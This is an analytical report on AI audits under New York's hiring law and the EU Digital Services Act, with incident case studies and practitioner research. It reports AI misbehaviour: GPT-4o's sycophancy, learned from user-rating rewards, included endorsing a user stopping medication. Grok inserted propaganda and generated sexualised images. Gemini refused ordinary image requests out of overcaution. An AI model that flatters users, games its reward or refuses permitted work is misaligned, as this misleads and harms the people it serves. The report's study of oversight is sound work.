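Pooling results across jobs can hide gaps, because gaps that favour different groups cancel out. Suppose a system recommends 60 of 100 Black applicants and 40 of 100 white applicants for one job, and 40 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 white applicants for another. In each job, the group recommended less often has an impact ratio of 40/60, or 0.67. When the two jobs are pooled, the system has recommended 100 of 200 applicants from each group, and the ratio is 1.

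Bommasani and colleagues counted a position as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was too large to be plausibly due to chance. For two groups with selection rates s₁ and s₂ and applicant numbers n₁ and n₂, they calculated:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p is the selection rate for the two groups combined, and z has to be at least 1.96. In the example, z is 0.2 / √(0.25 × 0.02), or about 2.8, so each job would count. When researchers test hundreds of positions, some will reach 1.96 by chance. The percentages in the table are corrected so that no more than 5 per cent of the flagged positions are expected to be false alarms. Without this correction, the figure for Black applicants would be 17.6 per cent.

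The 10.6 per cent amounts to 82 positions, which received about 26 per cent of all applications from Black applicants. About 31 per cent of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If Black applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have succeeded at this stage. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants is 29,320.

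The study of seven models may still be correct. Seven is a small sample compared with the 555 models in the later data, and the outside researchers had checked a constraint on training rather than results among real applicants. A model can satisfy the constraint on its training data and still produce a gap if applicants differ from the people in that data. Bommasani and colleagues couldn't see how pymetrics developed its models, so they can't say whether this happened.

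The data run from December 2018 to December 2022, before Local Law 144 took effect and before employers widely used language models to read CVs, so they can't show the effects of the law or of newer tools. About 60 per cent of applicants did not report their race. The researchers expect this to make them undercount adverse impact, partly because they tested only positions with enough applicants who reported their race. For any particular position, though, the missing data could make the ratio too high or too low.

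They also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job. An employer can sometimes justify a low impact ratio by showing that the test predicts performance and that no fairer alternative would do as well. The evidence of unequal recommendations is therefore enough to begin an investigation, but it doesn't prove illegal discrimination.

### Rejected by every employer

In the same records, where many employers relied on one vendor, applicants were rejected for every position more often than chance would produce. Among people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent were recommended for none. If the four decisions were independent, this would happen to only about 3 per cent of people at the average rejection rate of 41.8 per cent (0.418⁴). Among those who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent were recommended for none, which is also more than chance would produce. Kim and colleagues'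 simulation of 20 employers suggested that shared errors between models could have this effect, and these records show the effect in real recommendations.

This is partly because pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so one bad session could affect applications to several employers. In a few cases, different employers also used the same model. By contrast, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies, and found that rejections by different companies were consistent with independent decisions.

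The researchers then had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But an applicant choosing among related positions would need to apply to about 25 to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below one in 1,000, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. An audit of one employer can't detect this problem, because each employer sees only its own rejections.

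Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors report adverse impact for each position. New York's guidance appears to let auditors combine results across positions and even employers, so an audit of the pymetrics models could have looked reassuring. However, the ratio for a single position is very imprecise when only 30 applicants come from one group. An auditor could publish both the pooled and separate ratios, with the number of applicants behind each.

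### Audits of large platforms in the European Union

For harmful content, the largest set of compulsory audits comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA). Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. These companies must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including the spread of illegal content and harm to children. Zornetta (2026) explains in *Beyond Self-Reporting* that they must also pay an independent auditor each year to check whether they have met this duty and others in the Act, such as reporting accurately on how they moderate content. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

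An auditor might sample posts that a platform removed and check whether each user received a reason and a chance to appeal. Every case could pass even if the platform left most hate speech online, because the sample contains none of the posts the platform missed. To estimate how much harmful content users see, the auditor would have to sample posts the platform left up.

Zornetta studied the first 19 audits, published in late 2024. Most auditors relied heavily on the platforms' own documents and processes, and gave limited evidence of independent testing. The auditors still found material errors in nearly every platform's transparency reports. Correcting these errors helps the researchers and regulators who use the reports, but correcting a count of removed posts doesn't change which posts the platform removes.

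The auditors were more cautious about systemic risks. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found that they mostly checked whether platforms had documented a process for assessing risks and had matched each risk to a countermeasure. An industry group of audit firms advised its members that they should often withhold an opinion when the European Commission was already investigating a platform. In the first round, auditors withheld opinions on the risk duties of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, saying that the Commission might hold important evidence they hadn't seen.

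X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave a partly negative opinion. It found, for example, that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system affected the risks. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on risk, citing the Commission's investigation, and then hired a different auditor, BDO, which withheld its opinion on the duties under investigation. A company that can choose and replace its auditor has some influence over the findings, even if it never asks for favourable ones.

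KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that the share of positive opinions on individual duties rose from 72 per cent in the first round of audits to 79 per cent in the second, while negative opinions fell from 11 to 6 per cent. KPMG audits some of the platforms, so it has an interest in the system's success. The second round also included four more platforms than the first. KPMG's percentages add up to 100 without any withheld opinions, so withholding an opinion instead of giving a negative one would make the results look better.

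The results were worst for the procedure that most directly affects users, the duty to notify people promptly of a moderation decision and explain how to challenge it. On this duty, 43 per cent of the reports contained a negative opinion. KPMG also found broad compliance with a code of conduct on hate speech, but uneven results on removing content. These findings show whether platforms followed a rule, not how much hate speech or other harmful content users saw before and after an audit.

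Liberties, a European civil liberties group, compared the first two sets of platforms' own risk reports and found no meaningful change in how they described and addressed threats to elections and public debate. The platforms may still have improved in other areas or made changes they didn't report. They have since published a third set. Tech Policy Press has built a searchable library of the reports (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*), which should make it easier to compare them from year to year.

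Researchers could test the effect on content more directly by taking random samples of the posts users see on platforms just above and just below 45 million users. Trained raters would label the posts without knowing which platforms face audits. If violations fell more on the audited platforms, that would be evidence that the Act as a whole reduces them. Separating the effect of the audits from that of the Act's other duties would be harder, because both begin at the same threshold.

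The audits will soon extend to ChatGPT, which the Commission classified as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the additional duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. A chatbot is easier to retest than a social network because an auditor can send it the same prompts every year. If the auditor publishes the rates of violations and wrongful refusals each time, the reports could show whether the chatbot's behaviour changed.

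### The case for compulsory audits

Supporters of compulsory audits can argue that these failures come mainly from how governments wrote and enforced the rules. Without Local Law 144, employers would probably have published very few of the 116 audits. More than half of those audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so some employers disclosed unfavorable results. Voluntary audits depend on companies that expect to look good or whose systems outsiders can test without permission.

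Auditors told Groves and colleagues that the law gave them a way to start conversations about bias. Some clients who had denied that their tool had a problem came to accept that it did, and some gave auditors access to more data after a worrying first result. One auditor said the work gave clients a single document describing the AI system, which other staff could use to question it. These are changes in attitudes and paperwork, but an employer can hardly improve a tool without knowing what it does. One interviewee saw the law as a poor first attempt that would make later ones better.

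*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reports that some employers also stopped using the tools, even though the city had not yet taken any enforcement action. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. These withdrawals are the clearest sign that the law has affected which systems applicants encounter. Whether they made hiring fairer depends on what replaced the tools, since recruiters who read CVs themselves have biases too, and the law doesn't require audits for those biases.

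The hardest question is whether to add a pass mark. Meta's housing settlement had one, and a court could enforce it. But a pass mark encourages companies to choose a calculation that passes, perhaps by pooling positions until the gaps cancel out. The Justice Department would also object to any rule that pressured employers to equalise results across racial groups. Without a pass mark, an employer risks a modest fine if it hides a bad ratio, but gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue if it publishes one. Legislators could reduce this problem by protecting employers from some liability if they publish a poor result and correct it within a set time.

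Other proposed changes are less controversial. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to a public archive, keep old audits available, and identify the tool's version and the dates of the data. Researchers could then follow the same tool from year to year. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access to their data, because a vendor can see patterns across employers that no single audit would reveal.

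### Audit duties in December 2026

Several American states passed laws on AI auditing in 2026. The table's descriptions of these laws come from the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition is an advocacy group that advised on the Illinois bill and testified for the California bills.

| Law | Who it applies to | What it does | Status |
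|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers that use certain hiring tools | Requires a yearly independent bias audit, with no pass mark | In force since July 2023 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Requires a yearly independent audit of compliance with the Act | In force, with ChatGPT due to meet the added duties by the end of December |
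| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of the most advanced AI models | Requires a yearly independent audit | Passed in 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors | Set up a process for writing audit standards, and bar unregistered auditors | Passed in 2026 |
| Virginia HB 797 | A state commission | Orders a study of how to license AI auditors | Passed in 2026 |

Two better-known laws don't require a yearly external audit like New York's. The EU's AI Act classes hiring tools as high-risk, but their providers can generally assess their own compliance. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of its duties on these tools, though in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, relied on impact assessments that businesses could carry out themselves. The state postponed the law in 2025.

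The Californian laws address the lack of agreement about who counts as an auditor, a weakness that Groves and colleagues found. The Illinois law applies to developers, who can change a model directly, whereas New York's applies only to employers who rent one. However, the Illinois audits support a wider set of rules on catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and internal governance. A developer could probably satisfy them without anyone running a paired test or counting hateful outputs.

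## Incident reports and staff accounts of review inside AI companies

Outside auditors rarely learn who inside a company approved a change, or what warnings those people had heard. After a public failure, the company sometimes explains this, and journalists, courts and former employees may add what it left out. OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google all had some form of review before the failures in the table, but the review failed in a different way each time.

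| Company and date | What went wrong | How it got past review |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A ChatGPT update flattered users and endorsed harmful decisions | Reviewers had no test for this fault |
| xAI, May 2025 | Grok raised "white genocide" in unrelated conversations | Someone bypassed the review |
| Meta, August 2025 | Internal rules allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children | Reviewers approved the rules |
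| Google, February 2024 | Gemini produced historically false images of people | A correction for bias had side effects that testing missed |

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, went through four kinds of check before release. Automated tests covered personality and skills such as maths and coding. Experienced staff chatted with the new version in what the company called "vibe checks". Safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly concerned malicious users, though some covered topics such as suicide. Finally, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings and how they used it.

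The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users.

Small changes can add up. Suppose the main signal carries 70 of 100 points of weight, and three teams each propose a new signal worth 10 points. Any one addition reduces the main signal's share to 70/110, or 64 per cent. All three together reduce it to 70/130, or 54 per cent. Teams that test their additions separately won't see the combined effect, so tests on the final version have to catch it.

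OpenAI's tests did not catch sycophancy in a new version of its model before launch. The automated results generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not specifically flag sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for its models prohibited sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time, but the release process had no test for it. The company had to weigh the testers' vague concerns against the good results, and it decided to launch.

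The user trial was a weaker check than it seemed because OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings as part of both the model's training and its evaluation. A model that had learned to please people at the expense of honesty would do well on both. The training and the test therefore had correlated errors, in the sense used earlier for pairs of reviewers. The testers' impressions were more independent, but OpenAI gave them less weight.

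OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. Over the weekend, it monitored early use and concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users had posted, including one in which ChatGPT endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, states that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a fault lasting a few days could reach many of them.

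OpenAI then committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and user trials look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests and to announce small updates. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that the company had not published technical details of its fixes, arranged independent verification of them or revealed who authorised the release.

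There is some evidence that outputs changed. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5 per cent to less than 6 per cent on prompts designed to provoke them. It had no such figure in April. But OpenAI chose the prompts and scored the replies itself, and GPT-5 differed from its predecessor in many other ways, so the improvement can't be credited to the new review alone.

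### Grok's unreviewed prompt changes

Elon Musk's company xAI also had a review process for changes to the system prompt of Grok, its chatbot, which answers users publicly on the social network X. In February 2025 an employee added an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the employee hadn't asked anyone for confirmation. Users, who could read the prompt, noticed the line and complained, and xAI removed it. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, argued that the system was working as it should. Public access to the prompt had exposed the fault, but a release review is supposed to catch such a change before it reaches users.

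At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone again changed Grok's prompt, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. For several hours, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. One user had asked it to confirm a baseball player's salary, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Users and journalists noticed almost at once.

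In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI acknowledged that someone had "circumvented" its review process, but it didn't name the person or explain how. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, set up a team to monitor responses around the clock, and add checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review. Only the added checks could stop a bad change before release, though the other two measures could help people find it sooner.

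In July these measures failed to prevent a worse incident, in which Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update to another part of Grok's code, made late on 7 July, had brought old instructions back into use. Staff noticed the responses on the morning of 8 July, and the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot.

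The old instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so in a thread that already contained hate speech, it tended to produce more. xAI found the lines responsible by removing parts of the instructions and comparing the results. A reviewer could have run a similar test before the update went live.

The May promise concerned employees who edit the prompt, but the July fault came through a different piece of code, so a reviewer who read only the prompt file could have missed it. A more reliable check would capture the full text the model receives, after the software has assembled it, and run the test prompts on that.

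xAI did continue to publish its prompts. A week later, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it disclosed that its newest model sometimes searched for Musk's views when a user asked for its opinion. The company changed the prompt and posted the details. This made the correction visible to outsiders, but a published prompt can't reveal what a model will do with it.

### Grok's sexualised images

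*Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post article by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, draws on documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities, but the warnings had no effect. The staff also had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. For most of 2025, xAI's own safety team consisted of two or three people.

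Meanwhile, the rules for labelling data became looser. The company had at first told several teams to skip sexual material so that the chatbot would not learn to produce it. By summer 2025, one person who worked on the image generator had been told that labelling AI-made nudes was fine. The same person often saw requests to "undress" someone and estimated that Grok complied about 90 per cent of the time. Loosening the labelling rules, which are a procedural control, probably made harmful output more likely.

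In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into X. X's existing filter for child abuse material mainly checked images against a database of known ones, so it would not automatically recognise a newly edited photograph. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok generated three million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January 2026, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors and that Grok refused to produce anything illegal. Neither he nor xAI responded to the Post's detailed questions.

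Other former employees gave similar accounts. The Decoder reports that one told The Verge there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", and a source told CNN that Musk had pushed back against guardrails for Grok. Former staff may have grievances, and different outlets may have spoken to the same people. The documents the Post obtained support the general picture but don't confirm every detail.

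On 14 January X announced restrictions to stop Grok from undressing real people (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters then tested Grok with a series of prompts. It still produced such images in some cases, even when they told it that the person had not consented. However, the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* notes that Grok's public account on X no longer produced as many of them. The restrictions seem to have reduced public exposure without removing the capability.

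This episode also exposes a gap in the EU's compulsory risk assessments. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X had not mentioned Grok as a possible risk in any of its three annual reports, and that in one of them it had classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". An auditor who checks how a platform handles the risks it lists can easily miss a product it left out. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is part of X's service or a related system. The European Commission has not yet decided its case. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in early December 2026, but Vergnolle questions whether new rules will help if regulators don't enforce the existing ones.

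The British regulator's investigation is also unfinished. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated in October, Ofcom is now concentrating on X's duties to protect people from illegal content. While gathering evidence, it found a separate fault that let accounts with no proof of age see pornography on X in certain conditions. The company changed this immediately after Ofcom raised it. A regulator that can demand internal information may get a specific fault fixed long before it decides whether anyone broke the law.

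### Meta's approved rules

Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, approved the rules that caused a scandal over its chatbots, according to a Reuters investigation carried in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The rules, a document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", defined which chatbot responses staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products.

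The rules let chatbots have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children but prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. They banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people based on protected characteristics. Under that exception, a chatbot could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

A rater who followed these rules perfectly would have approved responses that most people would consider harmful. More training or closer supervision of raters would only have made those approvals more consistent. Likewise, a developer can successfully train a model to follow a written policy and still get bad behaviour if the policy is bad.

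The fault became public in August 2025 because Reuters obtained the document and asked Meta about it. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, removed the passages on romantic conversations with children, and called them erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. It conceded that it had enforced those policies inconsistently. It had not revised some other passages that Reuters asked about, and it declined to release the new version.

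It is unclear why so many specialists approved the document, but court filings show that some staff had objected to related decisions. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes internal documents from a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico. According to the documents, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had approved minors' access to chatbot companions that safety staff warned were capable of sexual interactions. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* quotes an employee's message saying that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls and that the leaders of the generative AI group had pushed back.

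Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages in the filings. According to Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg overruled safety teams on teen access to sexualized AI chatbots*, a colleague wrote in a February 2024 summary that Zuckerberg wanted fewer restrictions than the safety teams did, but still wanted to block explicit conversations for younger teenagers. Meta objected that the state had relied on selected documents. Fortune (2026) reports that a jury ordered the company to pay $375 million in March 2026. The lawsuit was largely about child exploitation and addictive design on Meta's social networks, so the verdict doesn't settle what happened in the review of the chatbot rules.

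After the Reuters report, a Meta spokesperson admitted that earlier guidelines had been inadequate and described new limits on conversations with teenagers as "interim changes", according to The Decoder (2025). Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* summarises revised guidelines given to contractors, obtained by Business Insider, which were meant to prevent age-inappropriate conversations. In January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on a new version. These changes to rules and access don't show how much the chatbots' behaviour changed.

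### Google's correction for bias

Google's failure began with an attempt to make the image generator in its Gemini chatbot less biased. Image generators had tended to show doctors as white men and cleaners as minority women. Google, which already reviewed AI products against published principles, tuned Gemini's image generator to show a range of people and launched it in February 2024.

Within about three weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms and of American founding fathers who were not white. Gemini also refused some ordinary requests, such as for pictures of white people. On 22 February Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong* that the tuning had not allowed for cases that clearly should not show a range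 of people, and that the model had become much more cautious than Google intended.

Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, later blamed the failure mostly on a lack of thorough testing. A test could easily have missed it if reviewers looked only at the average score. Suppose they use 950 general prompts, such as "a doctor", and 50 that describe a particular historical group. If the tuning improves 400 of the general results and spoils all 50 historical ones, the average score rises substantially. Reviewers would need to report the two sets separately, much as "Gender Shades" separated error rates by skin type and sex.

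Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised staff better launch processes, more tests and more red teaming. Google restored the generation of images of people in August 2024 with a newer image model, at first only for paying users. It had withdrawn a popular feature for six months, which suggests that editing the system prompt would not have been enough.

The overcorrection doesn't seem to have recurred on that scale, but the original bias may have returned. In December 2025 the Guardian reported that a newer Google image generator, when asked for a volunteer helping children in Africa, almost always drew a white woman surrounded by Black children. A company embarrassed by an overcorrection has a reason to correct too little next time, so it has to keep prompts that check for each error in its release tests.

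### Interviews and surveys of practitioners

Practitioners describe similar problems in products that never made the news. In 2019, for *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Kenneth Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 people who worked on machine-learning products and surveyed 267 more. Teams often learned of serious fairness problems from customer complaints or press coverage, as the four companies did.

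For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Michael Madaio and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to design a fairness checklist. Much of the existing fairness work depended on individuals who raised the issue on their own initiative. Participants thought a checklist could give those people formal support and turn improvised efforts into a routine. They also worried that colleagues would tick the boxes without thinking, particularly if the checklist didn't fit how a team already worked.

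Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), and authority and incentives came up repeatedly. Most described reactive work, in which companies acted after pressure from customers, the press or regulators. Employers also tended to reward staff for product results rather than for preventing harm. An engineer who delays a launch to investigate a gap between groups may miss a target that affects their pay, and nobody sees the problem that the delay prevented.

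For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. Launch dates took priority over ethical concerns, which were hard to express in the metrics managers used. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships these staff relied on to get anything done. Raising a problem could therefore be a personal risk, especially for employees from marginalised groups. The sycophancy case fits this account quite well, since a tester's unease was weighed against favourable numbers shortly before a launch.

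Newer studies suggest these complaints persist. For the doctoral dissertation *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine practitioners. Many described weak enforcement of ethical standards and pressure to put speed first. Several wanted binding outside rules because, without them, they had to justify fairness work against deadlines and budgets each time.

In *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026) tested a more structured review, adapted from safety engineering, on recruitment at a machinery company and a public university. Staff and fairness experts first mapped each step of the process and who carried it out. They then looked for "hazards", such as a step where one person applies a subjective standard, rated each by likelihood and severity, and proposed changes such as independent review or a collective decision.

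The analysis found hazards in up to 27 per cent of the steps and other elements of a process. Staff thought the hazards were relevant and most of the proposed changes were appropriate, but warned that circumstances in their organisations might prevent some of the changes. The researchers measured these opinions but did not count who was hired before and after. They have therefore shown that the method can find plausible problems, but not yet that it reduces unequal outcomes.

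These studies all rely on what people chose to tell researchers. People who volunteer for interviews about AI ethics probably care about it more than their colleagues do, and may be more frustrated. A product manager might describe the same dispute as a reasonable decision about an uncertain risk. Still, the accounts come from many companies over several years, and the court filings and post-mortems describe some of the same conflicts.

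### Whether decoupling explains the failures

Ali and colleagues describe what they found as decoupling, an idea that John Meyer and Brian Rowan developed in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because regulators, customers and professional bodies expect them to. A company with an ethics board looks responsible, which helps it win contracts and recruit staff, whether or not the board improves its products. If following a formal procedure would disrupt daily work, managers can keep both by separating them. They leave goals vague, inspect little and trust staff to sort out the details.

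This need not involve deliberate deception. Managers may sincerely believe in a review and still approve an exception every time a launch is urgent. The theory predicts that procedures will be weakest where outsiders reward organizations for having them but can't easily see whether they're used, as is often the case with AI companies.

In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished this gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends, where staff follow a procedure faithfully but it does little to achieve its purpose. A company would close the first gap by enforcing its procedure and the second by changing it.

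xAI's record in early 2025 fits the original idea best. An employee changed the prompt without approval in February, and someone did so again in May, so the rule evidently didn't control who could edit it. X's risk reports are another good example, because the company completed a required assessment every year without mentioning a product that later caused enormous harm. A single breach would be weaker evidence. Any rule can be broken once, and a company that investigates and closes the loophole is trying to make the rule govern its work.

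OpenAI's staff ran the tests and based the release decision on the numerical results, but the tests didn't measure sycophancy. Google's tuning strongly affected its product, but in more situations than the company intended. Stricter compliance with existing procedures would have changed little at either company. Both needed different tests, and OpenAI also needed a rule that testers' doubts could delay a launch.

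Meta's case is harder to classify. Its internal rules applied directly to the people who trained its chatbots, so the procedure was closely tied to the work. But the company also said that its policies prohibited sexualised content involving children. If so, the stated policy was disconnected from the detailed rules, and an auditor who read only the general policy would not have seen the problem in the raters' instructions.

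### Reviews that stopped a release

Companies have much less reason to publicise a review that worked. *Money, mimicry and mind control* (2021), by Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters, gives a rare account of such reviews, drawing on interviews with the heads of AI ethics at Google, Microsoft and IBM. In 2020 Google's cloud division considered helping a financial firm use AI to decide whom to lend to. After weeks of internal discussion, it turned the project down because the system might perpetuate racial, gender or other biases. Google had also blocked new features for analysing emotions, and IBM had rejected a client's request for an advanced face recognition system.

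These reviews clearly affected what the companies sold. Their effect on overall bias is uncertain, because the financial firm could have gone to another supplier or relied on its own loan officers. The accounts also came from the people who ran the reviews, who had an obvious interest in showing that their panels had real power.

Outsiders can see a delay more easily when the company has already announced a release date. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model to run more safety tests, and released it in early August. Outsiders can't tell from the delay alone whether the extra tests led to any changes in the model.

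Without such cases, a company with good review and a company with none can have the same public record. Suppose one company makes 1,000 changes in a year, 50 of them harmful, and its reviewers stop 48. Another makes 40 changes, two of them harmful, and has no review. Both have two public incidents. Journalists also pay more attention to famous products, and a biased ranking of job applicants is much harder to notice than a chatbot that praises Hitler. The four cases therefore can't show which kind of failure is most common.

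A company could measure its reviewers' catch rate, the share of faults they find, without waiting for an incident. It would plant known faults, as in the test of reviewer agents described earlier, in the queue of changes awaiting review and block their release by other means. The faults might include a prompt line that encourages flattery, an outdated instruction and a filter that refuses harmless questions about religion. The sample would need to be fairly large, because if reviewers caught 18 of 20 planted faults, the true rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent. The company could then publish the catch rate along with the number of real changes its reviewers had blocked and how often a manager had overruled them.
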